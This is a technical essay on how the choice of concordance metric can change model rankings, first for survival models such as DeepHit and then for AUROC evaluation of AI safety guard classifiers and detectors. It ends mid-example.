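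They count three practices as C-hacking: selective reporting, comparing models on different indices, and comparing models without explaining how their survival curves were converted to risk scores. They think the third is the most likely to happen by accident, and cite four papers that left out the explanation, two of them among the nine. The review is too small to estimate how often the omission led to a wrong conclusion.

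### Three models and 300 rats

To demonstrate the problem, Sonabend and colleagues used a dataset of 300 laboratory rats with three predictors: litter, treatment and sex. They fitted a Cox model, a random survival forest and a gradient boosting machine to a random two thirds of the rats and tested them on the rest. They trained the boosting machine, which combines many small models, to maximise the C-index itself. The Cox model gave both risk scores and curves, the forest gave only curves, and the boosting machine gave only risk scores.

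| How they calculated the C-index | Cox | Forest | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's, on the model's own risk score | 0.859 | – | 0.831 |
| Uno's, on the model's own risk score | 0.861 | – | 0.853 |
| Antolini's, on the curves | 0.852 | 0.757 | – |
| Harrell's, risk by the forest's best date | 0.859 | 0.897 | – |
| Harrell's, risk by a random date | 0.859 | 0.851 | – |
| Harrell's, risk by the forest's worst date | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
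| Harrell's, expected mortality | 0.859 | 0.878 | – |
| Harrell's, mean time, curves dropped to zero at the end | 0.859 | 0.871 | – |
| Harrell's, mean time, curves left unfinished | 0.141 | 0.104 | – |

The Cox model's score hardly changes, because under proportional hazards all the reductions rank people in the same order. Antolini's index should give that order too, so the small drop to 0.852 probably comes from something like the treatment of ties. The two scores of 0.500 probably come from a date so early that every predicted curve was still at 1, which would tie every pair. Excluding that row and the last one, the forest's scores range from 0.757 to 0.897. It beats the Cox model in three rows and loses in two.

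Sonabend and colleagues give four ways in which an author could report these results:

- By Antolini's index, the Cox model is the best of those that predict curves, with 0.852 against the forest's 0.757.
- With expected mortality, the forest is best, with 0.878 against the Cox model's 0.859.
- By Uno's index, the Cox model is the best of those that predict risk scores, with 0.861 against the boosting machine's 0.853.
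- The forest is best with a C-index of 0.897, followed by the Cox model with 0.861 and the boosting machine with 0.853.

The first three statements are true and make clear what they compare, but an author who had seen the table could pick whichever one had their preferred model winning. The last statement compares the forest's score on its best date with the other two models' scores on Uno's index. These numbers are all in the table, but they measure different things.

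Mixing indices in this way can even rank the boosting machine first, although it scores lower than the Cox model on both indices that they share. The boosting machine's 0.853 by Uno's index is just above the Cox model's 0.852 by Antolini's index, and well above the forest's 0.757.

### A mean that ranks backwards

The scores of 0.141 and 0.104 come from the same predictions as the other rows, though they would normally suggest very poor models. Sonabend and colleagues attribute them to taking the mean of survival curves that never reach zero. The mean survival time is the sum of the possible times, each multiplied by its probability. If a curve ends at 0.9, 90% of the probability isn't assigned to any time, and a naive calculation leaves it out.

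Suppose that events can happen only in week 80. A rat with a 40% chance of the event gets a "mean" of 0.4 × 80 = 32 weeks, while a rat with a 10% chance gets 8 weeks. The safer rat appears to have the shorter survival time, so the ranking is reversed. For the Cox model the reversal is exact, since 0.141 is 1 − 0.859. The forest's 0.104 is close to 1 − 0.897, where 0.897 is its best score. Two packages, lifelines and mlr3proba, made it easy to calculate such a mean, though mlr3proba has since been changed.

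An analyst who sees a C-index of 0.104 can at least tell that something is wrong. The Python package pysurvival would hide the problem because, as Sierra and colleagues point out, it reports the larger of C and 1 − C. It would report 0.104 as 0.896 and 0.141 as 0.859, so a backwards ranking would look excellent and the forest would appear to beat the Cox model.

### Five models and 1,937 patients

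Sierra and colleagues ran a larger test on breast cancer data from the METABRIC study, a common benchmark for survival models. They had complete records for 1,937 patients, of whom 1,125 had died. The models predicted time to death from nine characteristics, including age, treatment and the activity of four genes.

Sierra and colleagues compared a Cox model, a random survival forest and three neural networks. DeepSurv assumes proportional hazards, Cox-Time lets the effects of patient characteristics change over time, and DeepHit predicts the probability of death in each time interval without assuming a particular form for the hazard. They split the patients into five groups and made predictions for each group with models trained on the other four. They then passed the predictions to ten functions from nine R and Python packages.

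The table compares two of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. The middle column uses restricted mean survival time as the risk score, counts only pairs in which the first death came within ten years, and adjusts for censoring.

| Model | Restricted mean | Antolini's index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.635 (0.611–0.659) | 0.632 (0.605–0.654) |
| DeepSurv | 0.640 (0.617–0.667) | 0.634 (0.611–0.656) |
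| Forest | 0.640 (0.617–0.664) | 0.659 (0.634–0.686) |
| Cox-Time | 0.641 (0.617–0.671) | 0.649 (0.625–0.674) |
| DeepHit | 0.591 (0.568–0.616) | 0.660 (0.639–0.689) |

DeepHit is last in one column and first in the other. Sierra and colleagues also found that DeepHit consistently ranked first by Antolini's index and last by the versions that need one risk score per patient. Results for the two proportional hazards models, Cox and DeepSurv, barely changed.

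### How DeepHit's training favours one index

DeepHit's training objective probably explains much of the reversal. Lee, Zame and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHit*, trained the network to minimise the sum of two terms. One is a likelihood term, which rewards giving high probability to what happened. The other is a ranking term, which adds a penalty for each comparable pair:

penalty = exp( −(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) / σ )

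Person i died first. Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the predicted probabilities that persons i and j would die by the time of that death, and σ controls how steeply the penalty rises. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.37 for a pair in the right order by 0.1, 2.7 for a pair in the wrong order by 0.1, and 20 for a pair in the wrong order by 0.3. Antolini's index uses the same comparison, since F is 1 − S, so training pushes the curves towards the order that raises the index.

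Lee and colleagues also measured performance only with Antolini's index. On their version of METABRIC, with 1,981 patients and 21 characteristics, DeepHit scored 0.691, a Cox model 0.648 and a forest 0.672. When they removed the ranking term, DeepHit's score fell to 0.646, so its whole advantage over the Cox model came from that term.

These scores can't show whether the ranking term improved the predictions or only fitted them to the index. Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019), in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, also measured the Brier score averaged over time, which depends on the probabilities themselves. On METABRIC, DeepHit had the highest Antolini score of seven methods, 0.675, but also the worst Brier score, 0.184, slightly worse than a plain Cox model's 0.183. The gap was wider on a much larger dataset of customers leaving a music streaming service,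 where DeepHit again had the best Antolini score, 0.888, but a Brier score of 0.147, worse than a linear Cox model's 0.127.

Kvamme and colleagues attribute this to how they chose DeepHit's settings. They searched for the settings with the best concordance, which on the streaming data resulted in a weight of 0.001 for the likelihood term and 0.999 for the ranking term. Sierra and colleagues, who reused published settings, list a weight of 0.2. *DeepHit with Competing Risks*, a tutorial for pycox, a Python library that implements the model, applies this weight to the likelihood term. If the R package that Sierra and colleagues used does the same, their ranking term had a weight of 0.8.

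Tuning a model's settings by an index can raise its score on that index, even when the training has no ranking term. Kvamme and colleagues tuned one forest by Antolini's index and another by the concordance of expected mortality, then scored both by Antolini's index. The forest tuned by Antolini's index scored slightly higher on all four of their smaller datasets (0.652 against 0.649 on METABRIC, for example), but its average Brier score was no better on three of them.

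Training a model towards an index doesn't guarantee that it will rank first on that index. In *Beyond Cox Models*, Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) chose every model's settings by Antolini's index, yet DeepHit didn't rank first on it for any of their six datasets. DeepHit also had the worst Brier score on five of them.

### The same index in different packages

Sierra and colleagues also found that two packages can give different values for what seems to be the same index. One reason is that packages can treat ties differently. A model that gave every patient the same risk score would get 0.5 from a package that gives half credit for ties, but 0 from pycox's implementation of Antolini's original index, which gives no credit for them.

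Counting tied pairs made almost no difference on METABRIC, because few patients shared a time or a prediction. Rounding survival times to whole months raised the number of pairs with equal times from 246 to 7,150, but even then, counting those pairs changed no model's score by more than 0.001. Tied predictions are more common when a model has only a few coarse inputs. Sierra and colleagues fitted a Cox model on age alone, then rounded the ages of the test patients. Counting tied predictions raised the score in pycox and pysurvival and lowered it slightly in the R packages pec and Hmisc.

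Adjusting for censoring can make a bigger difference. Uno's index weights each pair by 1/G², where G is the estimated probability that a patient is still under observation at the time of the earlier death. The weight is 4 when G is 0.5 and 400 when G is 0.05, so a few late deaths can dominate the result. The usual protection is a time limit, which excludes pairs whose earlier death comes after it. But pysurvival applies the weights without offering a limit, and scikit-survival applies a limit only if the user sets one. scikit-survival also estimates the weights from the training patients, while most other packages use the test patients, and its confidence intervals were wider as a result. pycox lets users supply a censoring distribution but doesn't use it in the C-index, although a user could reasonably assume that it does.

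With a ten-year limit, most packages gave similar scores and rankings whether or not they used weights. Sierra and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 patients at each of several levels of censoring. Under heavy censoring, the unweighted indices moved further from the values they would have had without censoring. The weighted index in pec was closer to those values on average but varied more between datasets, so neither approach is always better.

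The evaluation date can also change the order of the models. *Deep Survival Machines* (2020) reports concordance on METABRIC at three dates, the quartiles of the event times. DeepHit scored 0.691, 0.626 and 0.585, while a Cox model scored 0.620, 0.620 and 0.629. Reporting only the earliest date would therefore put DeepHit well ahead of the Cox model, even though it was well behind at the latest.

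### How much the two experiments establish

The rat experiment used one small dataset and one random split, and Sonabend and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. The survival curve for all the rats ends at 0.81, which implies that fewer than a fifth of them had a recorded event. A test set of 100 rats would contain fewer than 20 events on average. Each rat with an event would account for roughly a twentieth of the comparable pairs or more, so ranking one such rat last instead of first could lower the C-index by about 0.05. The forest led by only 0.019 when the models were scored by expected mortality, so the experiment can't establish which model would do better on new rats. But every row of the table uses the same predictions and test rats, so the changes of winner within the table come from the scoring method.

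The METABRIC results are stronger evidence of DeepHit's fall than of any order among the other four models. By Antolini's index, DeepHit led the forest by only 0.001, and all five confidence intervals overlap. With the restricted mean, the other four models were within 0.007 of one another, and their intervals overlap too. Overlap doesn't rule out real differences, because Sierra and colleagues tested all the models on the same patients, and an interval for the difference between two models would be more informative. But DeepHit's interval with the restricted mean overlaps only the Cox model's and lies just below the other three. DeepHit's intervals for the two methods don't overlap each other, while the Cox model's score changed by only 0.003 between methods. This suggests that DeepHit's fall is mostly due to how the two methods handle its curves.

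Sierra and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models varied between folds, each of which had fewer than 400 test patients. Many papers on new survival models report a single split, so their results may depend on a lucky one. Pooling the folds caused a different problem. DeepHit predicted very similar curves for the patients within a fold, but the general level of the curves differed between folds. If it predicted restricted means of 150 to 155 months in one fold and 160 to 165 in another, every patient in the first fold would rank as higher risk than every patient in the second, whatever their health. When Sierra and colleagues pooled all the folds and used one risk score per patient, DeepHit's results were particularly low.

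The choice of horizon may have counted against DeepHit. Sierra and colleagues used a horizon of 355 months, or nearly thirty years, for the restricted mean, although they give ten years as a medically sensible example. The middle column of the table therefore ranks deaths within ten years by a score that covers almost thirty. DeepHit might have fared better with a ten-year horizon, since it did much better at early dates in *Deep Survival Machines*.

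Sonabend and colleagues recommend expected mortality as the reduction, but Sierra and colleagues disagree. They found that on METABRIC, expected mortality often ranked the models differently from the restricted mean, largely because it is sensitive to survival probabilities near zero.

The difference between the datasets may explain why only one team had trouble with expected mortality. When survival probabilities stay high, −ln S is close to 1 − S. At S = 0.81, for example, −ln S is 0.21 and 1 − S is 0.19. Summing 1 − S over evenly spaced times gives the same ranking as the restricted mean, so the two reductions should nearly agree on the rat data. They do agree closely, with expected mortality at 0.878 and the mean with curves dropped to zero, which amounts to a restricted mean, at 0.871. On METABRIC, more than half the patients died and some predicted curves reached zero. The rat data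 were unlikely to reveal the problem with expected mortality, so the later criticism is the better guide wherever predictions approach zero.

### A different question or a manipulated answer

The winner can change without anyone manipulating the results. Rossi and colleagues argue that researchers have often underestimated flexible models by scoring them with Harrell's index, which assumes that the ranking of patients never changes over time. On METABRIC, the models that don't assume proportional hazards did best by Antolini's index but no better than the rest by Harrell's. On an artificial dataset with strongly non-proportional hazards, the neural network SurvTRACE scored 0.9 by Antolini's index, about 0.1 more than a boosting model that assumes proportional hazards. The two scored about the same by Harrell's index.

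Rossi and colleagues calculated Harrell's index from each person's predicted risk of dying by each of three fixed dates, then averaged the results. In their artificial dataset, most of a person's risk usually falls in one of 16 short intervals. Someone likely to die in the tenth interval and someone likely to die in the fourteenth both have almost no risk of dying by an early date, so a score based on that date can barely separate them. Ranking them by predicted median survival time would probably put them in the right order. The result is good evidence against fixed-date scores for such data, but weaker evidence against all methods that use one number per person.

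Sonabend and colleagues, in their preprint, called Antolini's index a poor choice for comparing models because it can't score a model that outputs only risk scores. That objection doesn't apply to METABRIC, where all five models gave survival curves. One METABRIC column compares patients' survival probabilities at the time of each death, and the other compares their expected months of life within the horizon. A model can be better at one comparison than the other. Gandy and Matcham had the true curves in their simulations to judge which model should win, but nobody has them for real data.

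Lee and colleagues named Antolini's index, gave its formula and applied it to every model in their comparison. Their METABRIC result is a fair answer to the question they set, though it doesn't show that DeepHit is the better model in general. The statement about the rat data that puts the forest first with 0.897 compares scores from different indices, so it would be misleading even if its author had made an honest mistake. An author who saw the whole table and reported only the Antolini result, or only the expected mortality result, would be reporting a true like-for-like comparison, but it would be manipulative not to disclose that choice.

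## Why a classifier with one probability is largely protected

Survival comparisons can go wrong because there are several ways to turn a predicted curve into one number, and they can put people in different orders. A classifier that gives each prompt a single probability of harm leaves much less room for this. Its protection depends on five conditions:

1. The outcome is yes or no.
2. One number, p, describes the model's whole prediction for a case. (Guards that give a separate probability for each kind of harm don't meet this condition.)
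3. The ranking score is a strictly increasing function of p, so a higher p always means a higher score.
4. Every case goes through the same function.
5. No rounding turns different values of p into equal scores.

When all five hold, AUROC is the same whichever function the evaluator picks. The proof is short. If h is strictly increasing, then h(p) > h(q) exactly when p > q, and h(p) = h(q) exactly when p = q. AUROC depends on the scores only through these comparisons:

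AUROC = ( 1 / (n₁n₀) ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[pᵢ > pⱼ] + ½ · 1[pᵢ = pⱼ] )

Here i runs over the n₁ harmful cases and j over the n₀ benign ones. Replacing every p with h(p) doesn't change any term, so the total stays the same.

The most common alternative to p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Many classifiers compute this first and then convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, proves that the two rank inputs in the same order, because the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive. For example, log-odds of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73.

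The survival reductions also agree in this setting. Suppose a survival model covers only one date and predicts a probability p that the event will happen by then. The risk by that date is p, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − p), and the negative of the survival probability, which is the simplest version of the restricted mean, is p − 1. All three increase with p, so they rank people identically.

### The best score and its distortions

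No score has a higher expected AUROC than the true probability. Take two prompts whose true chances of being harmful are 0.7 and 0.4, independently of each other. The chance that only the first is harmful is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance that only the second is harmful is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For any two probabilities p and q, the difference between these chances is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

so it is always better to rank the prompt with the higher probability first. Unlike two patients with crossing hazards, two prompts with yes-or-no outcomes have only one better order, and ranking by the true probability gets every pair right in this sense.

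The Neyman–Pearson argument that Blanche and colleagues used for risk by a fixed date also applies here, and *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives it for yes-or-no outcomes in general. According to *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025), the best ordering also doesn't depend on the share of positive cases. A benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful therefore favours the same ordering as real traffic in which few are, as long as both contain the same kinds of harmful prompts and the same kinds of benign ones.

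There is an exception when outcomes depend on one another. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives an example, restated here for four prompts. With probability 1/2, prompts 1 and 2 are harmful and the other two are benign. With probability 7/16 only prompt 3 is harmful, and with probability 1/16 only prompt 4 is. Ranking by the true probabilities puts prompts 1 and 2 first and gives an expected AUROC of 31/48. Putting prompt 3 first raises this to 33/48, although prompt 3 is less likely to be harmful than prompt 1 or 2. This happens because AUROC divides by the number of harmful–benign pairs, which is four when two prompts are harmful but three when only one is, so each pair counts for more when prompt 3 is the harmful one.

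Byrne proves that this can't happen if the outcomes are independent or if the number of positive cases is fixed in advance. Benchmark designers often fix the number of harmful prompts, so the exception probably matters little for safety classifiers.

A more serious limitation is that any strictly increasing distortion of the true probability has the same AUROC as the true probability. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the reasons for AUROC's popularity, and it makes comparisons fairer when models use different scales. But it also means that AUROC ignores miscalibration, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out.

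Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides the log-odds by a constant T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Both probabilities fall, but their order stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma tended to be overconfident and that temperature scaling reduced their calibration error. The scaling would have left their AUROC unchanged. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard model Qwen3Guard did well on a ranking metric, but it had much higher calibration error than the paper's own guard and more often gave wrong answers with over 90% confidence.

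Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss a change in how a deployed classifier behaves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 such comparisons. If an update raises every score by about the same amount, the order stays about the same, but the old threshold flags many more benign prompts.

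### Getting one probability out of a language model

A guard built on a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "safe" and "unsafe", so it doesn't always provide a single probability of harm. *TWGuard* takes the first token's probability from the full list. Hu instead takes the probabilities of the two permitted answers and rescales them to add up to 1.

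Ranking prompts by the raw probability of "unsafe" can give a different order from ranking them after rescaling the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives one prompt 0.50 for "unsafe" and 0.50 for "safe". It gives another prompt 0.45 for "unsafe", 0.05 for "safe" and 0.50 for other words, such as the start of an explanation. The first prompt has the higher raw score, 0.50 against 0.45, but the second has the higher rescaled score, 0.90 against 0.50. The prediction has three possible outcomes, so one number can't describe it. A guard trained to answer with one of two words should put nearly all its probability on them, so the choice of method hardly matters. It could matter more for a general-purpose model that has only been instructed to choose between the two words.

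Another mistake is to rank prompts by the model's confidence in its answer, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. Confidence doesn't always rise with p. A prompt with a 0.60 probability of harm gets a confidence of 0.60, while one with a probability of 0.02 gets 0.98. Used as a harm score, confidence would put prompts that the model rates as clearly harmless near the top. It is suited to finding decisions that are likely to be wrong, which is how Hu uses it. Confidence expressed in words or on a scale is also unsuitable as a harm score by itself, so an evaluator has to combine it with the verdict before calculating AUROC for harm.

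Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. Hu therefore reported only the verdicts and stated confidence of the reasoning model GPT-5.4-mini, and left its entries for probability-based metrics blank. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study that estimates whether security guardrails have made the right decision, left prompted models out of its AUROC comparison for a similar reason. These gaps are inconvenient, but filling them by calculating AUROC from the verdicts would be worse.

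### Scoring hard labels

A hard label is a verdict without a probability, such as "flag" or "don't flag". Suppose Guard X gives four harmful prompts probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.3, and four benign prompts 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt has the higher probability in 13 of the 16 harmful–benign pairs, so Guard X's AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Now suppose the evaluator has only Guard X's labels, with a threshold of 0.5. Guard X flags two of the harmful prompts and one of the benign ones. Six pairs have a flagged harmful prompt and an unflagged benign one, and count as correct. Two pairs have the reverse, and count as incorrect. In the other eight, both prompts have the same label, and each tie gets half credit. The total is 6 + 4 = 10, so the AUROC falls to 10/16, or 0.63.

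Guard Y is worse. It gives the harmful prompts 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.35, and the benign ones 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Output used for AUROC | Guard X | Guard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Labels at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Guard X beats Guard Y in both rows. But if Guard X's provider reveals only labels and Guard Y's provider reveals probabilities, Guard Y appears to win by 0.69 to 0.63. This is C-hacking in a new setting, because the comparison applies different reductions to the two models' outputs.

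For hard labels, the AUROC with half credit for ties has a simple formula. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that it is

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where sensitivity is the true-positive rate and specificity is the share of benign cases that the classifier leaves alone. Guard X's labels give (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625. This number is also called balanced accuracy, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25 or 0.7, Guard X's labels would score 0.75 instead of 0.63. Choosing a threshold therefore offers the same freedom as choosing the date for a fixed-time survival risk, which is exactly what AUROC is supposed to avoid.

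An AUROC computed from a moderator's labels alone could be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything in Hu's benchmark, would score about 0.54, and the more selective OLMo-2-7B would score 0.68. These figures fairly summarize the two models' verdicts, but we can't tell from them whether Llama ranks prompts poorly or only needs a higher threshold.

The AUROC of hard labels can also depend on the software, because programs may treat ties differently. If ties get no credit, the AUROC equals sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Muschelli's example is a test that detects 50 of 85 positive cases and correctly clears 52 of 84 negative ones. Its AUROC is 0.604 with half credit for ties and 0.364 with none. Four R packages, the Python library scikit-learn and SAS all gave 0.604. Stata gave 0.604 with the command roctab and 0.364 with rocreg. The R package fbroc reported 0.604 but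 by default drew a curve with an area of 0.364.

Muschelli prefers to give no credit for ties when a predictor is truly discrete. The usual half credit corresponds to drawing straight lines between the points of the ROC curve, and those lines include operating points that the test can't reach with a threshold alone. An operator could reach them by flagging a random share of the tied cases, but then the same prompt might pass one day and be flagged the next.

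His second example supports this view. He splits each answer of the binary test into two grades, giving a four-grade scale with more possible thresholds. With half credit for ties, the AUROC stays at about 0.604. With no credit, it rises from 0.364 to 0.476, calculated from the counts in his table. The extra grades don't help to separate positive from negative cases, because within each half of the scale both are split between the two grades in almost the same proportions. It seems reasonable that a measure of ranking should not rise when such grades are added.

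Giving tied pairs no credit makes a model with many ties look worse than one with few, as happens with pycox's version of Antolini's index. So half credit is the better default for comparing models, though Muschelli is right that authors should state how they treat ties.

### Words, round numbers and probabilities of exactly 1

Coarse scores are a milder version of hard labels. Suppose the two guards report "low" for probabilities below a third, "high" for those above two thirds and "medium" for the rest. Guard X's AUROC then falls from 0.81 to 0.75, but Guard Y's rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

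Coarsening gives each newly tied pair half credit, so it lowers AUROC if the model had ordered most of those pairs correctly and raises it if the model had ordered most of them incorrectly. Guard X had ordered three of its four newly tied pairs correctly, and Guard Y only one of its four. So the better guard, X, lost its lead even though both guards use the same three words. Giving every model the same coarse scale avoids the unfairness of comparing different scales, but it doesn't recover the lost information.

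The share of tied pairs limits how much the coarsening can change AUROC. If a quarter of the harmful–benign pairs are tied, as they are for Guard X with three words, a finer score that split the ties but kept the rest of the order could raise or lower AUROC by at most 0.125. Reporting this share would let readers see whether ties could account for the AUROC gap between two models.

Language models often give only a few distinct scores when asked for a probability. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers on nearly 40,000 public emails, some legitimate and some phishing or spam. BERT, an older and smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were only prompted for a probability, produced 11 and 10 respectively, and neither ever gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7.

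Recalibration can't fix this, because any function of the score must treat two emails with the same score alike. Bista and colleagues applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores, but the thresholds for Claude still fell between the same two scores. The original scores and both recalibrated versions flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails when the target was 1%. Isotonic regression can also create ties, because it gives different scores on the same step a single value. It never reverses the order of two cases, but the new ties can change AUROC.

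Repeating the question helps. With random sampling, GPT-4o gave 33 different scores in a single run and 105 when its scores were averaged over three runs. The share of phishing and spam caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at nearly the same false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Bista and colleagues credit the finer scores, but averaging also smooths out random variation between runs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a prompted model that gets three attempts has an advantage over one that gets a single attempt, so a fair comparison should give both the same number or report the extra runs.

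A coarse scale can still be better calibrated than a fine one. Hu found that confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model that had both. An evaluator who wants meaningful probabilities may therefore prefer the stated numbers, while one who wants to rank many cases may prefer the token probabilities. Using stated numbers for one model and token probabilities for another in the same AUROC table would mean comparing scores that contain ties with finer scores.

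A computer's number format can also round probabilities. In the common 32-bit format, a log-odds above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1, so prompts with log-odds of 18 and 25 are tied. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used to run many language models, this happens at a log-odds of around 6, or a probability of about 0.998. Saving probabilities to two decimal places rounds everything from 0.995 upwards to 1. Overconfident guards are affected most because more of their scores are near the ends of the scale. Storing the log-odds at adequate precision and ranking by them directly avoids these ties.

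### A separate adjustment for each group of cases

All the adjustments so far apply the same function to every case. If the function differs between cases, AUROC can change a lot even when no score is rounded. This happened in the pooled DeepHit results, because the general level of the predicted curves differed between folds. Deliberately using different adjustments for different cases can greatly improve a safety detector.

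*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) presents detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag unusual inputs. One of them, FreqMask-KM, converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features and groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. It assigns each new input to the nearest cluster and scores it by its distance from that cluster's centre, measured on the features that are most often active.

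Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on six language models. The benign test cases included two kinds of text that were missing from the training data, and FreqMask-KM scored much of this unfamiliar text as suspicious. Its AUROC ranged from 0.267 to 0.750, so it did worse than chance on some of the models. They then labelled 2% of the unsafe inputs, 2% of the unfamiliar benign ones and half of the ordinary safe ones, and used these labelled inputs to adjust the scores. On the remaining inputs, AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.987.

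The adjustment replaces the score s with

g = a_c · s + b_c

where the numbers a_c and b_c depend on the cluster c. If every cluster had the same positive a and the same b, g would be a strictly increasing function of s and AUROC would stay where it was, as Chen and colleagues themselves note. With different numbers for each cluster, two inputs can change places.

In this invented example, safe inputs are usually about 100 units from the centre of cluster 1 and about 10 units from the centre of cluster 2. The last column shows each distance divided by the usual distance for its cluster.

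| Input | Cluster | Distance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Benign | 1 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Benign | 1 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Harmful | 2 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Harmful | 2 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Benign | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

The raw distances order five of the nine harmful–benign pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.56. In all four misordered pairs, the harmful input is in cluster 2 and the benign one is in cluster 1. Dividing every distance by 100 would not change the ordering or the AUROC, but the adjusted scores order all nine pairs correctly.

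The real clusters differed similarly. Chen and colleagues found that, on the language model LLaMA3-8B, the threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, and more than half in 7 others. They also allowed a_c to be negative, which reverses the order within a cluster. This helps where unsafe inputs lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

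Differences of scale are only part of the explanation, because the clusters also contain very different mixtures of inputs. On each language model, two to nine clusters held half of all the unsafe inputs, and one to three held half of the unfamiliar benign ones. These two sets never overlapped. One cluster on LLaMA3-8B had 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones. The adjustment can therefore do well by learning which clusters are dangerous, even if distance separates safe from unsafe inputs poorly within each cluster. This may be why about ten labelled examples of each kind were enough to raise AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

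Using this information is legitimate because an operator can find an input's cluster without knowing whether the input is harmful. A score that uses the cluster may also be closer to the true probability of harm. If the operator deploys the adjusted detector and the inputs it receives cluster as the labelled ones did, the higher AUROC is a real improvement.

The experiment is a weak test of the second condition. Chen and colleagues' labelled inputs and test inputs didn't overlap, but they came from the same collections. A new type of attack might fall in a cluster that the adjustment has marked as harmless. Chen and colleagues argue for learning only from safe examples mainly because new attacks keep appearing, so a stricter test would leave whole categories of unsafe input, and whole sources of benign text, out of the labelled sample.

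Clusters may also reflect where the data came from. Bista and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could identify the source of an email with 97.7% accuracy, and these sources often contain mostly harmful or mostly benign material. If a benchmark takes its harmful prompts from one source and its benign prompts from another, a separate adjustment for each cluster may partly learn to recognise the source. AUROC would then rise on the benchmark but perhaps not in use. An adjustment fitted on the test cases themselves would be worse, because it could use their labels directly.

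Adjusting only one of the competing models would also be unfair, because that model would get credit for labels that the others could have used too. Chen and colleagues avoided this by calibrating FreqMask-KM and its rivals with the same labels. With 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar benign inputs labelled, FreqMask-KM scored between 0.962 and 0.986. A Gaussian mixture model, a standard method for spotting unusual data, scored between 0.901 and 0.985, and it beat FreqMask-KM by 0.985 to 0.969 on the language model GPT-OSS-20B.

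## Safety classifiers that output more than one probability

A guard that gives each prompt one probability of harm needs no reduction. Many guards give several numbers, such as a probability for each kind of harm or a score for every token, and evaluators have to combine them into one score per prompt before calculating AUROC. As with survival curves, different ways of combining them can rank the same prompts differently. But a safety benchmark usually has a yes-or-no label, which indicates the method to use.

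### The event-probability rule

A label such as "harmful" is an event, which either holds for a case or doesn't. If a model predicts a distribution over several outcomes y, and E is the set of outcomes that make the label positive, the probability of the event is

M(x) = P(E | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the outcomes in E

If the predicted distribution is true, no reduction has a higher expected AUROC than M(x). The label doesn't distinguish between the outcomes in E, so for AUROC each case is a yes-or-no outcome with probability M(x). The argument for a single probability therefore still applies, and the case with the higher probability should rank first. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), the condition is that the difference between two scores must have the same sign as the difference between the two event probabilities.

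The rule also applies to the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which many guard papers report. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. According to *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, the ROC curve of the true event probability is never below that of any other score. The true probability therefore has the lowest false-positive rate at every recall, and so the highest precision.

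Any other reduction needs a reason, and there can be good ones. For example, a guard model's probabilities for violence might be accurate while its probabilities for fraud are mostly noise. Leaving fraud out of the score could then raise AUROC, even though some of the harmful cases are fraud. A developer can check this on validation data. The score without fraud is then part of the model, and rival developers should have the same chance to adjust their scores.

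### Why survival times have no such event

The C-index measures how well a score predicts which of two people has the event, here death, first. This depends on both people, so there is no single outcome whose probability can be calculated for each person separately. The time that decides the comparison also varies from pair to pair. With a fixed date t, the outcome for each person is death by t, and the predicted risk of that outcome is the best score for the time-dependent AUC.

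Sometimes no single score per person can order every pair well. Suppose three patients have these possible years of death, with each patient's years equally likely and independent of the other patients'.

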